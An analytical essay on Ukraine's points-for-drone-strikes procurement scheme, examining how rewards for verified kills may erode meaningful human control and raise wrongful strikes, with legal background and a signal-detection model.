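# Points for drone strikes and meaningful human control

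## What human control over a drone strike means

The Army of Drones Bonus is a Ukrainian government programme that awards military units points for verified drone strikes, which the units spend on more equipment. A person still makes the final decision and has full authority to refuse, but the programme rewards strikes. Diplomats, lawyers and campaigners have argued for more than a decade about how to keep a person in charge of weapons, but they have mostly been concerned with machines that choose their own targets. Whether a decision made under this incentive is still a judgment depends on what human control over a strike consists of, which people define quite differently.

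Such a scheme is commonly called gamification. *From Game Design Elements to Gamefulness* (2011), by Sebastian Deterding, Dan Dixon and colleagues, gives the standard definition: "the use of game design elements in non-game contexts". Points, levels, time limits and leaderboards are all design elements in this sense. The definition deliberately excludes game technology, so goggles and a hand controller don't make a drone unit gamified, even if they make a strike look like a racing game. The unit becomes gamified only when it adopts a design element such as scoring. The definition applies whatever the purpose, so a fitness app and a ranking of drone units can both qualify.

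### One strike, step by step

An FPV ("first-person view") drone is a small aircraft, usually with four rotors, that a pilot flies using video from its camera. It usually blows up along with its target. Methods differ between units and change every few months, so what follows is only a common pattern in Ukraine.

A separate reconnaissance drone usually searches for targets. It circles higher than the strike drone, with a better camera, and sends video to a command post, where soldiers watch the screens. One of them notices a vehicle under netting, or two figures walking along a tree line, and has to work out whose side they are on, whether they carry weapons and which way they are going. An officer at the post then decides whether the target is worth using a drone on, checks for friendly troops nearby and assigns the strike to a crew. Some crews also search for targets on their own in an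 area their commander has assigned. They receive approval before take-off, when nobody knows what they will find.

The crew sits in a cellar or dugout some kilometres behind the front. One soldier fits the explosive and arms it. The pilot puts on goggles and flies, while a navigator follows the map and the reconnaissance video and talks to the command post. The flight lasts minutes. For most of it the pilot sees fields and roads in a grainy picture. The picture often gets worse near the end because hills and trees block the radio signal as the drone descends and because the enemy jams it. (Drones that trail an optical fibre largely avoid both problems.) So the pilot frequently relies on what other people have said about the target until the last few seconds. The attack drone's video stops at impact, but the reconnaissance drone records what happens before and after. The unit uses that recording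 to decide whether to send another drone and, under the points scheme, as proof.

A strike can be called off at several points. The soldier at the screen can say that the figures might be civilians, the officer can refuse the target, and the crew can decline to launch. During the flight, the officer, who has the better view, can order the pilot by radio to break off, and the pilot can swerve away until a second or two before impact. With some newer drones, this last chance ends sooner because the pilot marks the target on the screen and software steers the final stretch, even if the radio link fails. Landing an armed drone is dangerous and the battery may not last for the way back, so a crew that breaks off will often lose the drone anyway or look for something else to hit.

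No one person in this chain makes the whole decision. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, think this is true of modern warfare generally. They cite an account that describes 24 stages, from the political decision to go to war to the execution of an attack, with people at each level weighing what they know at the time.

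### The rules the crew has to apply

Many of the judgments these people must make are legal. The main rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that binds both Ukraine and Russia.

- Distinction: attackers may aim only at combatants, at civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and at military objectives. If they doubt whether a person is a civilian, they must treat that person as one.
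- Proportionality: attackers must not launch an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive beside the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Harm to enemy soldiers does not enter the sum.
- Precaution: attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target and to spare civilians. They must cancel or suspend the attack if the target turns out to be an unlawful one.
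- Hors de combat ("out of the fight"): nobody may attack a person who has surrendered, fallen into enemy hands or become helpless through wounds or sickness, provided that the person commits no hostile act and does not try to escape.

A wrongful strike is one on a person or object that the attacker may not lawfully attack, whether the cause is malice, haste or bad video. When an FPV crew attacks a single soldier in an empty field, proportionality rarely matters, but distinction and the protection of people hors de combat matter a great deal. The relevant facts can change while the drone is in the air.

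Van Diggelen and colleagues retell a case from a US colonel who fought in Afghanistan. Taliban fighters fire from the roof of a small apartment building, and nobody knows whether families are inside. The soldiers can destroy the building, go in after the fighters at greater risk to themselves, or withdraw. Van Diggelen and colleagues find that the principles of distinction and proportionality offer little guidance there, so a person has to judge the case. Most arguments about human control are ultimately about who makes this judgment and when.

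### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers usually sort weapons by where a person stands in the "loop" of finding a target, deciding whether to strike it, and striking. With a human in the loop, the weapon does not strike until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and strikes targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody supervises the weapon or is able to intervene once it is running.

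Official definitions treat a weapon as autonomous if a person only supervises its strikes rather than approving them. The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, quoted in Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), counts a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further operator input after activation, even if an operator is watching and can override it. A group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) has been drafting a text at the United Nations in Geneva. Its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), similarly described a system that identifies, selects and engages a target with no operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon would still fall into this category if a person had set the target parameters beforehand.

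An FPV drone that a pilot steers until impact falls outside both definitions. A drone that locks on to its target for the final stretch is a less clear case. Van Diggelen and colleagues say that a guided torpedo makes no moral decision when it hits, because people made that decision before launch. They contrast it with a naval mine that waits for a certain acoustic signature and an unmanned vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat, but concede that nobody can define the boundary sharply. A drone that follows one marked truck for a few seconds is much closer to the torpedo.

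Van Diggelen and colleagues suggest that hand-flown drones raise no problem of human control. They write that the remotely flown US drones of the years after 2001 raised ethical concerns but did not spark the debate over human control, because people decided on each weapon release. But the same chapter gives a reason to doubt that this is enough. They argue that human control requires enough time and enough awareness of the situation, and that a person who lacks these was never in control. Such a person becomes a scapegoat for design faults, a role they liken to the crumple zone of a car. Loop terminology describes where a person sits in the process, but not what that person knows or why they approve a strike.

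### From a slogan to two conditions

"Meaningful human control" began as an attempt to close this gap. Article 36, a small British campaign group named after the treaty article on reviewing new weapons, brought the phrase into use in 2013. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, a founder of the group, developed the idea further in a briefing paper for UN delegates, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016). They started from the premises that it is unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that a person who presses a fire button because a computer indicates it, with no real awareness of the situation, does not have substantive control. They called for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human action with a chance to intervene, and accountability.

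The core of meaningful human control has changed little across definitions. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) draws on two earlier reviews for the elements that existing definitions share: a trained and informed operator, a way to intervene with enough time to use it, a well-tested system, and accountability from design to decommissioning. States have never agreed on one definition, and Devitt's 2023 chapter calls the word "meaningful" subjective and ambiguous. A more important weakness for strikes that earn points is that all the shared elements could be present and an operator could still approve strikes for a bad reason.

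*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the Delft philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, borrows the notion of "guidance control" from the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had developed it to explain when people are morally responsible for what they do. As Devitt summarises it in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021), a person has guidance control when they can reason through an action beforehand, can change course in response to ethical considerations, and decide through their own decision-making mechanism. Coercion, indoctrination and manipulation undermine this control.

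Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for meaningful human control. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the moral reasons that bear on the decision and to the facts that make those reasons apply. The system includes the human operators and can include the organisation around them. Under the tracing condition, the outcome must be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do and that others may rightly hold him or her responsible for what the system does.

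Suppose a pilot is closing in on a soldier who drops his rifle and raises his hands. If the drone turns away because the pilot saw the hands, or because the officer saw them and shouted, the system tracked a reason that mattered. If the drone flies on because the picture was too poor to show the hands, tracking failed. It failed just as much if the pilot saw them clearly and carried on out of anger or to keep a promise to the unit. A human steered the drone in all of these cases, so steering is not sufficient for tracking. On this theory it is not necessary either, since a mine-clearing robot could track the right reasons with nobody touching the controls. I think this gap between steering a drone and responding to the right facts best describes the problem with scored strikes.

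### "Judgment", "control" and "command"

The United States has avoided the word "control". Its 2012 directive called for commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) explain in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* that US officials found "control" misleading and too restrictive because it suggests a tool that needs constant human input. They also quote the US delegation, which argued to the UN experts that an operator might control every aspect of a weapon but exercise little judgment, if any, when "only reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes" that the weapon recommends.

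The US delegation made this argument to defend automation, and added that automation could itself be a way to put human judgment into effect. Still, its point about the button is nearly identical to the second premise of Roff and Moyes, who wanted new restrictions that Washington opposed. The US example concerns a machine's recommendation, but the same reasoning applies to a pilot who strikes whatever target the command post names. The UN draft of December 2025 combined the two vocabularies by calling for "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

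The UN talks have not produced binding rules. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 states parties decide by consensus. The experts adopted their report on 4 September 2026. Their chair told a preparatory meeting that the report kept a requirement of human control and judgment, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The Washington Post reported that the United States and Russia had forced out a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). Austria complained at the same preparatory meeting that important paragraphs had been lost at the last minute. The review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Russia rejected the word "negotiate" until "elaborate"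 replaced it at about 3:30 a.m., according to Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the experts now have 2027 and 2028 to elaborate an instrument, and that states will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome and repeated its call for rules that preserve "meaningful human control". In Washington, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, but the government had published no new version by late September, according to Tan (2026) in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a Xinhua report that relays the Washington Post.

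Some military researchers would drop "control" for a different reason. Hepworth and colleagues propose "meaningful human command" instead. In military doctrine, command covers responsibility, decisions and leadership, while control concerns the execution of orders. Many Western armies practise "mission command", in which a commander states the purpose and limits of a mission and lets subordinates decide how to achieve it. Hepworth and colleagues want to treat autonomous machines similarly, because constant human intervention slows the machine down and depends on a radio link that an enemy will try to cut.

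They illustrate this with a fictional ground vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander picks one of three routes, puts concealment ahead of speed, and tells the vehicle to report any deviation that would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour of 7%. The vehicle asks for permission, detects that its message has not got through, and takes the detour because it serves the commander's purpose. The commander approves it afterwards. This outcome is sensible for an ambulance, but it would be much harder to accept from a weapon that had lost contact and had to decide whether a man on the ground was surrendering. The example does not test the proposal on a choice of that kind.

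Devitt had used the phrase earlier, in the 2023 chapter, for a somewhat different idea. Patients can write down in advance which treatments they would want if they became unable to decide. Devitt suggests that commanders could likewise write an "advance control directive" for an autonomous system, after long work with it in simulations and exercises, because careful deliberation cannot keep pace with fast combat. Van Diggelen and colleagues note that deciding early allows more time to think but relies on less accurate information about the scene. An FPV strike already combines early and late decisions, since the crew receives orders and priorities before the flight and the pilot takes a last look at the target seconds before impact.

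### A working test

Taken together, these accounts yield four conditions for saying that a person exercises meaningful human control over a strike:

1. The person knows what the target is and what the strike will do.
2. The person has the time and the means to check, and to stop.
3. The person decides for reasons that the law and the mission make relevant.
4. Others can hold the person to account.

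Knowledge requires more than a correct guess. Devitt's 2021 chapter describes a combatant who identifies someone as a civilian because Médecins Sans Frontières is helping them. The belief is true, but the organisation also treats fighters, so the combatant is right by luck. A pilot who hits a real enemy position based on a vague description is lucky in the same way. The condition also allows a pilot to rely on others to find the target, provided that they were in a position to know and passed on their doubts along with the coordinates.

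A pilot's time and means to check a target depend heavily on equipment. A pilot who gets clear video over an optical fibre can keep checking until impact, but one whose video breaks up before the drone reaches the target cannot, however conscientious. An officer with a good overhead view can make up for the lost video only if the radio works and the pilot listens.

The accountability requirement comes from the tracing condition and from nearly every definition since Roff and Moyes. Video helps because it lets an investigator see roughly what the crew saw. But accountability cannot make up for a lack of knowledge or time. Punishing a pilot who had no chance to see that a soldier was wounded would only make that pilot the scapegoat that van Diggelen and colleagues warn about.

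The condition about reasons is the most contestable of the four. Hepworth and colleagues do not include it in their list of common elements, and it rests on the tracking condition and on the American insistence that approving a strike does not by itself amount to judging it. One could object that it asks too much. If control required pure motives, hardly anyone in any war would have had it, because soldiers act from mixed motives. A pilot may want to protect the infantry, avenge a friend and impress a commander on the same flight.

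On a more workable reading, the test is what the pilot's decision depends on. A pilot passes if he or she would have turned away had the figure been unarmed, wounded or raising his hands, and would have struck on the same evidence without the extra motive. A pilot who wants revenge but still breaks off for every surrendering soldier passes. A pilot who starts to accept weaker evidence that a figure is a combatant, because a hit would bring some benefit, fails even if every target so far has turned out to be lawful.

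## How Ukraine's points scheme works

A Ukrainian drone crew earns points, called ePoints, for its unit's account. Brave1, a government body that connects the armed forces with weapons makers, checks the video proof of strikes. It also runs Brave1 Market, the online shop where units spend their points on drones, ground robots and electronic warfare equipment.

### From a strike to a delivery

A claim for points needs two video recordings. According to Denys N., a pilot in the 152nd Jaeger Brigade cited in Shevko's *Ukraine's drone war gets gamified* (2025), one must show the approach from the FPV drone, and the other must show the result in zoomed footage from a reconnaissance drone filming at the same time. The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (spring 2026) also reports that each submission needs at least two supporting videos.

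The Post describes a submission that the Spartan Brigade of the National Guard made that April. In the first video, the attack drone closes in on a soldier in a field. He notices it at the last moment, throws his hands above his head and starts to run, and the picture cuts out. In the second, a surveillance drone films his motionless body and zooms in on his face. The Post interprets the gesture as panic. Raised hands can also mean surrender, although this soldier was running, and a second or two of video may not be enough to tell what he meant. Video submitted as proof of a hit can therefore also raise the question of whether the strike was lawful.

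Many real hits earn no points because crews cannot confirm them. The FPV drone's signal may cut out just before impact, or the reconnaissance drone may be correcting artillery fire. A soldier of the 411th drone regiment told Shevko that his crews fly ten or fifteen kilometres behind Russian lines, where they cannot confirm what they hit, so those missions do not count.

The unit then uploads its evidence to DELTA, the armed forces' battlefield information system. In a Forbes article reposted by MEXC, one front-line commander described preparing a daily montage of clips for the reviewers. Reporters for the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* met some of these reviewers in an anonymous office block in Kyiv. The reviewers go through thousands of strikes a day, classify each as "hit" or "destroyed", and credit the unit responsible. Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister who helped devise the scheme,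 told the New York Times that they rely on time stamps and visible destruction (Barker, *Ukraine has gamified its war effort*, 2025). Two state bodies shared the checking during the first year. According to dev.ua's *e-points 2.0*, a 2025 Cabinet resolution gave it to Brave1, which also runs the programme.

It is often hard to tell whose hit it was, because artillery, mortars and several drones may all fire at the same target. "You can't kill the same Russian five times," Denys said. Stun, a drone commander in the Achilles regiment, told Barker that units had argued in chats over who struck a vehicle first. A soldier called Dymytro complained to the BBC that units spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits, and that some attacked vehicles that were already disabled to earn more points. Time stamps help settle disputes over hits, but attacks on disabled vehicles are harder to police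 because they can be a sensible way to stop the enemy from recovering them.

Once the reviewers approve a claim, the points appear in the unit's balance on Brave1 Market. An authorised member of the unit then logs in through DELTA and chooses from the catalogue, according to *How the military can obtain equipment through DOT-Chain Defence* by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. The order goes to DOT-Chain Defence, the Defence Procurement Agency's software, and the manufacturer delivers directly to the unit. The supplier, the unit's commander and the agency all sign for the goods, and the state pays. The funding includes more than UAH 2 billion of unspent income tax on military and police pay, which the Cabinet moved into the scheme in September 2025, according to the ministry's *Government allocates over UAH 2 billion to Ministry of Defence*.

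Delivery used to be the scheme's main weakness. In June 2025 Captain Oksana Rubanyak, who commanded a drone assault company, told Shevko that her unit had been waiting since January for drones it had earned. By late August the average delivery took ten days, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation in *Military units have ordered drones worth over UAH 1 billion* (2025). In November 2026 goods in stock took about eight days to arrive, according to Mukhina (2026) in *What do front-line units pick most*.

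### The public rankings

Barker reported in October 2025 that an online leaderboard listed the top ten drone teams each month without their scores. Magyar's Birds, a large drone brigade, led the September list, ahead of the Alpha group of Ukraine's security service. Achilles came sixth. Shevko also describes separate rankings by category, such as most tanks destroyed.

Officials have since become more open about the totals. According to Brave1 figures in Petrov's *Brave1 details evolving “ePoints” systems for decentralised procurement*, units earned 914,101 points in one May, including 101,074 by the security service's Special Operations Centre "A" and 66,718 by Magyar's Birds. The year must be 2026, because the Birds' commander put their May 2025 total at a little over 25,000. Together, the two units earned 18% of the month's points, in a scheme with more than 400 units.

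Andrii Hrytseniuk, who heads Brave1, told Petrov that officials study the best units for methods worth copying and identify weak ones that need to improve. That is a reasonable use of the data, but a raw total is a poor measure of skill because it does not correct for a unit's size, its stock of drones or how many Russians are attacking its part of the front. A unit also needs drones to earn the points that buy drones, and Denys likened the scheme to football's Premier League, in which a team that starts without good equipment never catches up.

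### What each target is worth

The Cabinet agrees the point values, according to the Guardian's *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes ‘viral’* (2025). Senior officers influence them too. Shevko reports that an early increase in the points for infantry followed a heated meeting between the commander-in-chief and leading drone commanders, because some crews had been chasing armoured vehicles while Russian infantry came dangerously close. Fedorov told the BBC, "When we change the point values, we can see how motivation changes." The government therefore sets the values expecting them to influence what crews do.

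The Post says the point values are classified. The figures below are ones that officials, soldiers and reporters have made public. *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones* (Laichter, 2026) and *В пять раз больше мотивации* (Бондаренко, 2026) describe later changes. Some of the figures conflict with the rest, including one from The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

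| Target and result | Reported value | Date of report or change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier killed | 2 at first, 6 from October 2024, 12 from May 2025 | October 2025 | Barker |
| Soldier killed | 3 at first, then 6, then up to 12 | June 2025 | Shevko |
| Soldier killed | 6, up from 2 | July 2025 | BBC |
| Soldier wounded | 8 | October 2025 | Barker |
| Any casualty | 12 | 2026 | Petrov |
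| Soldier captured | Ten times a kill | July 2025 | BBC |
| Soldier captured with a drone's help | 120 | October 2025 | Barker |
| Drone operator killed | 3.2 | June 2025 | Shevko |
| Drone operator wounded / killed | 15 / 25 | June 2025, October 2025 | MEXC, Barker |
| Drone operator killed | Twice an infantryman | April 2026 | Laichter |
| Tank damaged or immobilised / destroyed | 20 / 40 | July 2025, 2026 | BBC, Petrov |
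| Tank destroyed | 8 | June 2025, August 2025 | MEXC, The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| Multiple rocket launcher destroyed | 10 | June 2025 | MEXC |
| Multiple rocket launcher destroyed | Up to 50, later up to 70 | July 2025, October 2025 | BBC, Barker |
| Jet-powered Geran-4 or Geran-5 drone shot down | Five times an ordinary Shahed | December 2026 | Laichter, Бондаренко |

The sources disagree about when the value of a soldier doubled to 12 points. Barker dates the change to May 2025, and Shevko reported the new value in early June. But the BBC still gave 6 in July, and Laichter and Digital State UA's government page *Drone Bonus Program* both date the doubling to September. The commander of Magyar's Birds said that in May 2025 the unit hit about 6,500 targets, including 2,221 soldiers, and earned more than 25,000 points. At 12 points each, the soldiers alone would have brought in 26,652. So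 the unit probably earned less than 12 points for most of them, and the higher value cannot have covered the whole month.

The low figure for tanks is harder to explain. A list from June 2025 gives 8 points for a tank and 12 for an infantryman, but Brave1 told the BBC a month later that a destroyed tank earned 40. The list can't be entirely wrong, because its values for drone operators match those Barker reported in October. Perhaps it reflects a short-lived revision. Brave1's director repeated the values of 20 and 40 in 2026, so they are safer to use.

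Laichter writes that the ministry introduced the double reward for strikes on drone operators in April 2026. If an infantryman was still worth 12 points, a drone operator would have been worth 24, almost exactly what Barker had reported six months earlier. Either the announcement mostly restated an existing reward, or the undisclosed point values had changed since Barker's report.

In Barker's list, a unit earned 8 points for wounding a soldier and 12 for killing him. The difference matters legally because a soldier whose wounds have left him helpless is hors de combat, yet the list gave four more points for his death than for his injury. It is unclear from the published accounts whether a second strike on him would earn the extra four points. More recent descriptions suggest that both outcomes now earn the same, which would remove the extra reward for killing a wounded soldier. Petrov gives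 12 points for "inflicting a casualty", and the Post describes a doubled award for gravely wounding or killing a soldier.

### A month's score

Suppose a unit has the results below in one month. The unit and its hit counts are invented. The point values come from Barker and the BBC, with the points for killing a soldier rising from 6 to 12 and a capture still worth ten times a kill.

| Result | Number (invented) | Points with a soldier at 6 | Points with a soldier at 12 |
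|---|---|---|---|
| Infantrymen killed | 60 | 360 | 720 |
| Infantryman captured | 1 | 60 | 120 |
| Drone operators killed | 3 | 75 | 75 |
| Tanks damaged | 2 | 40 | 40 |
| Tank destroyed | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| **Total** | | **575** | **995** |

The unit earns 73% more points with no additional hits. Infantry, including the prisoner, accounted for 73% of its points before the change and 84% after it. Destroying the tank used to earn as many points as killing nearly seven infantrymen, and now earns as many as killing just over three.

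Barker reports prices from a video that the commander of Ukraine's drone forces posted in June 2025. A basic attack drone cost 1.3 points, and one with a thermal camera cost 4.5. A Vampire, a heavy bomber drone that carries up to 33 pounds of explosives, cost 43 points. At those prices the invented unit could buy 13 Vampires before the change and 23 after it. A single 12-point kill would buy nine basic drones, so a crew could miss several times for every hit and its unit would still end up with more drones than it started with.

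In November 2026 the commander of the National Guard valued his units' 1.7 million points at $195 million, according to Укрінформ's *Нацгвардія накопичила на Brave1 Market понад 1,7 мільйона балів за бойові результати* (2026). That comes to about $115 a point, so the 12 points for an infantryman are worth roughly $1,400 in equipment.

### From a trial to a supply system

Shevko and Barker both say the scheme began as a trial in August 2024. Mills, in *How warfare has been 'gamified' in Ukraine*, says it began shortly after the full-scale invasion of 2022. That is probably when the wider Army of Drones campaign began, which raised money for drones, bought them, and gave the scheme its name. The BBC reported that in the early version of the scheme, units could exchange their points for cash to buy equipment.

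The present model dates from August 2025, when the government linked DELTA, Brave1 Market and DOT-Chain Defence. Units could spend points earned in June and any left over from earlier. By 25 August they had ordered 22,000 drones and electronic warfare systems for more than UAH 1 billion, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation.

Reports of how many units took part that year seem to conflict. Shevko counted more than 420 drone units by June, while officials told the Guardian that the number had grown from 95 in August to 400 in the autumn. The smaller number may cover only the units that had started using the new ordering system.

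The government then began to reward other work. By September 2025 units could already score with artillery and mines, and ministers added supply runs by ground robots, as dev.ua reported in *The government has expanded the "Drone Army.Bonus" program*. Reconnaissance units began to earn points for marking a target on a map for another unit's drone to hit. Fedorov called this "Uber targeting", after the taxi app. It means that the people who identify a target, and on whose word a pilot may have to rely, can now have points at stake as well. (Units also earn points for using AI-guided drones.)

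In March 2026 the ministry added snipers, army aviation and mobile fire groups, which are small air-defence crews that shoot at drones, to the scheme. It also introduced an "innovation multiplier", which gives extra points for new ways of using unmanned systems, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence in *Updated e-Points system*. The announcement does not include the multiplier's size or the method reviewers use to decide that a tactic is new. In the latest change, on 4 December 2026, the Cabinet amended its resolution to raise the reward for jet-powered drones.

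Fedorov oversaw most of this growth, first as minister of digital transformation and then as defence minister. Mills notes that he was removed from the defence ministry in July 2026. The government kept the scheme going without him, as the December increase shows.

By June 2026, more than 400 units had joined the updated programme and used points to order over 500,000 drones. Their orders came to more than UAH 33 billion in less than a year, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence in *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market*. Laichter cites an August ministry figure of $1 billion in orders during the first year. By November, according to Mukhina, units had ordered more than $2 billion worth of equipment from Brave1 Market. *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026) reports that they had received over 774,000 items. But the November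 totals may include purchases with ordinary money. Petrov notes that the shop also accepts hryvnia, and its full catalogue of 1,800 products is much larger than the 800 or so that the ministry listed for points in June.

About 95% of drone units take part, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “points-for-kills” procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front* (2026). How much they depend on the points is less clear. The ministry describes the equipment as a supplement to normal supply, and Shevko found in mid-2025 that many units got only a fifth of their drones with points. That share may well have risen since deliveries became faster.

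### Who receives the reward

According to the official accounts, the reward goes to the unit. The ministry's guide describes the points as credited to the unit, dev.ua's summary of the Cabinet resolution has an authorised person spending them, and UNITED24 Media describes them as accumulating in the unit's digital account. News reports often give the impression that pilots win the points for themselves. The Post described a competition among pilots with prizes for high scorers, and Melkozerova (2025), in *Points for kills*, wrote that the programme "rewards soldiers with points", though in her article the soldiers convert those points into equipment for their units. None of these accounts mentions a personal payment.

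A pilot can still care a lot about the score. Rubik, a 22-year-old pilot, had tracked one Russian soldier for weeks and hoped to earn his brigade at least six points by killing him (AFP report in the Taipei Times, 2025). Extra drones make his own work easier and may keep his comrades alive. Yuriy Fedorenko, who commands Achilles, told Barker that the equipment makes his soldiers confident that they will have the means to keep fighting.

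Pilots may also compete for standing within the unit. Andriy Poltoratskyi, another drone commander, told the Guardian that operators compete with each other, as do groups of operators and even the highest commanders. He added that the competition stops as soon as the Russians launch an offensive. Commanders perhaps have the most direct interest, since their units appear in the rankings and they are responsible for keeping those units supplied. They also decide which targets their crews attack.

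### What earns nothing

The published descriptions cover several kinds of work:

- killing, wounding or capturing enemy soldiers
- damaging or destroying vehicles, artillery and other equipment, including drones in flight
- finding targets for other units
- laying mines
- carrying supplies and evacuating the wounded with ground robots

A strike earns points only if it has adequate video and the object hit is on the list. A pilot called Red told Barker that another team had beaten his to an armoured vehicle, so his team burned the log raft that the vehicle was towing, but received no points for it.

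No account mentions points for recognising a civilian, waiting for a better look or breaking off an attack. The closest equivalent is the reward for capturing a soldier alive, which is ten times the reward for killing him. When a crew breaks off an attack, its unit forgoes the 12 points it might have earned and often loses the drone as well, which was worth 1.3 points at June 2025 prices.

The ministry's guide, dev.ua's summary of the resolution and the press reports also mention no deduction for a wrongful strike. Reviewers might refuse to credit a strike that looked unlawful, but the descriptions of their work cover whether a hit took place, how much damage it did and which unit was responsible. Even a refusal would not reduce the unit's existing balance. Ukrainian prosecutors and commanders can still punish a soldier for a war crime, whatever the score. Because the government keeps its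 list of values secret, an unreported penalty might exist, but it could deter a crew only if the crew knew about it.

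## Incentive theory: how a reward changes the decision to fire

A hit earns points and holding fire usually earns none, so one would expect a pilot to become more willing to strike a figure that may not be a valid target. Signal detection theory provides a way to calculate this effect. Engineers developed it in the 1950s to describe how a receiver picks an electronic signal out of noise. Psychologists and doctors later applied it to people making yes-or-no decisions from unclear evidence.

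### Overlapping evidence

*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates the theory with an eye test. In the example, normal eyes have pressures between 0 and 40, and eyes with glaucoma have pressures between 10 and 50. A reading of 25 could come from either, so a doctor who relies on pressure will make mistakes even when measuring carefully. But the doctor can choose the pressure above which to diagnose glaucoma. A cutoff of 30 misses some patients with the disease. Lowering it to 20 catches more of them but also wrongly flags more people with healthy eyes.

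Although a drone crew's evidence is messier, we can imagine ranking every figure on the screen by how much he looks like a lawful target, based on his clothes, what he carries, where he is heading and what other soldiers have reported. Enemy soldiers who are still fighting would mostly rank high, and civilians and soldiers hors de combat would mostly rank low. But the groups would overlap, because a farmer with a spade can look armed from above, and a soldier who throws up his hands may be surrendering or only startled. Better tools reduce this overlap but don't remove it. CREATE (2022), a research centre at the University of Southern California, makes the same point about algorithms that screen air passengers. However accurate the algorithm is, some harmless people will score higher than some dangerous ones, so somebody has to set a threshold.

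Each decision has one of four outcomes:

- Hit: the operator strikes a lawful target.
- Miss: the operator lets a lawful target go. (A drone that flies wide is a different matter.)
- Wrongful strike: the operator strikes a protected person. The general term is "false alarm".
- Correct restraint: the operator spares a protected person.

Two quantities determine how often each outcome occurs. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well the evidence separates the two groups, as the distance between their averages in standard deviations. At a d′ of 0, the operator is guessing. At a d′ of 2, an operator who saw one lawful target and one protected person side by side would pick out the lawful target about 92% of the time. The second quantity, the decision threshold, is the strength of evidence at which the operator chooses to strike.

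A sharper camera raises d′, which can increase hits and reduce wrongful strikes at once, whereas lowering the threshold for firing increases both hits and wrongful strikes. In a breast screening example from Swets and colleagues, a radiologist who orders more tests whenever the chance of cancer exceeds 5% might find 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly flag 20 of every 100 healthy women. At a 2% threshold, the same radiologist with the same images would find 95 cancers and wrongly flag 50 healthy women.

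### The best threshold

Suppose an operator assigns a value to each outcome and wants the best result on average. Striking a lawful target gains the value of a hit and avoids the loss from letting the target go. Striking a protected person forfeits the value of correct restraint and adds the loss from a wrongful strike. The operator should therefore strike only if the odds that the target is lawful are high enough for the expected gain to outweigh the expected loss.

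Those odds depend partly on what the operator sees and partly on how common lawful targets are in the area. Separating the two gives a formula that Swets and colleagues credit to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954):

β = [P(not a lawful target) / P(lawful target)] × [(value of correct restraint + cost of wrongful strike) / (value of hit + cost of miss)]

Here β is a likelihood ratio. If β is 5, the operator should strike only when the evidence is at least five times as likely to come from a lawful target as from a protected person. Swets and colleagues note that the thresholds people use in practice range from about 5 (strict) to about 1/5 (lenient).

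In an invented example, an operator has a d′ of 2 and works where lawful targets and protected people are equally common. A hit and correct restraint are each worth 1, a miss carries a penalty of 1, and a wrongful strike carries a penalty of 9. Then β is (1 + 9) / (1 + 1), or 5. If a points scheme raises the value of a hit from 1 to 4, β falls to (1 + 9) / (4 + 1), or 2. If the evidence for each group follows a bell curve and the two curves have equal width, the threshold for firing lies at d′/2 + (ln β)/d′ on the evidence scale, measured from the average for protected people.

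| | Hit worth 1 | Hit worth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| β | 5 | 2 |
| Threshold on the evidence scale | 1.80 | 1.35 |
| Certainty the operator requires | 83% | 67% |
| Lawful targets struck | 58% | 74% |
| Protected people struck | 3.6% | 8.9% |
| Wrongful strikes as a share of all strikes | 5.8% | 10.7% |

The operator sees just as well as before, is still in the loop and can still refuse, but now strikes two and a half times as many protected people. About one in four of the additional strikes is wrongful, a much higher rate than the average for all strikes, because they all hit targets the operator used to consider too doubtful to strike.

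This kind of change matters most for meaningful human control, since some people now die only because a hit earns more points. The exception would be if the higher reward reflected a real military need, such as when infantry were about to overrun a trench, because the operator would then be responding to a reason that bears on the mission. Even so, the law does not let attackers trade a civilian's protection against the usefulness of a hit. They must treat a person whose status is in doubt as a civilian. This rule sets no percentage for how certain they must be, but it clearly calls for a strict threshold.

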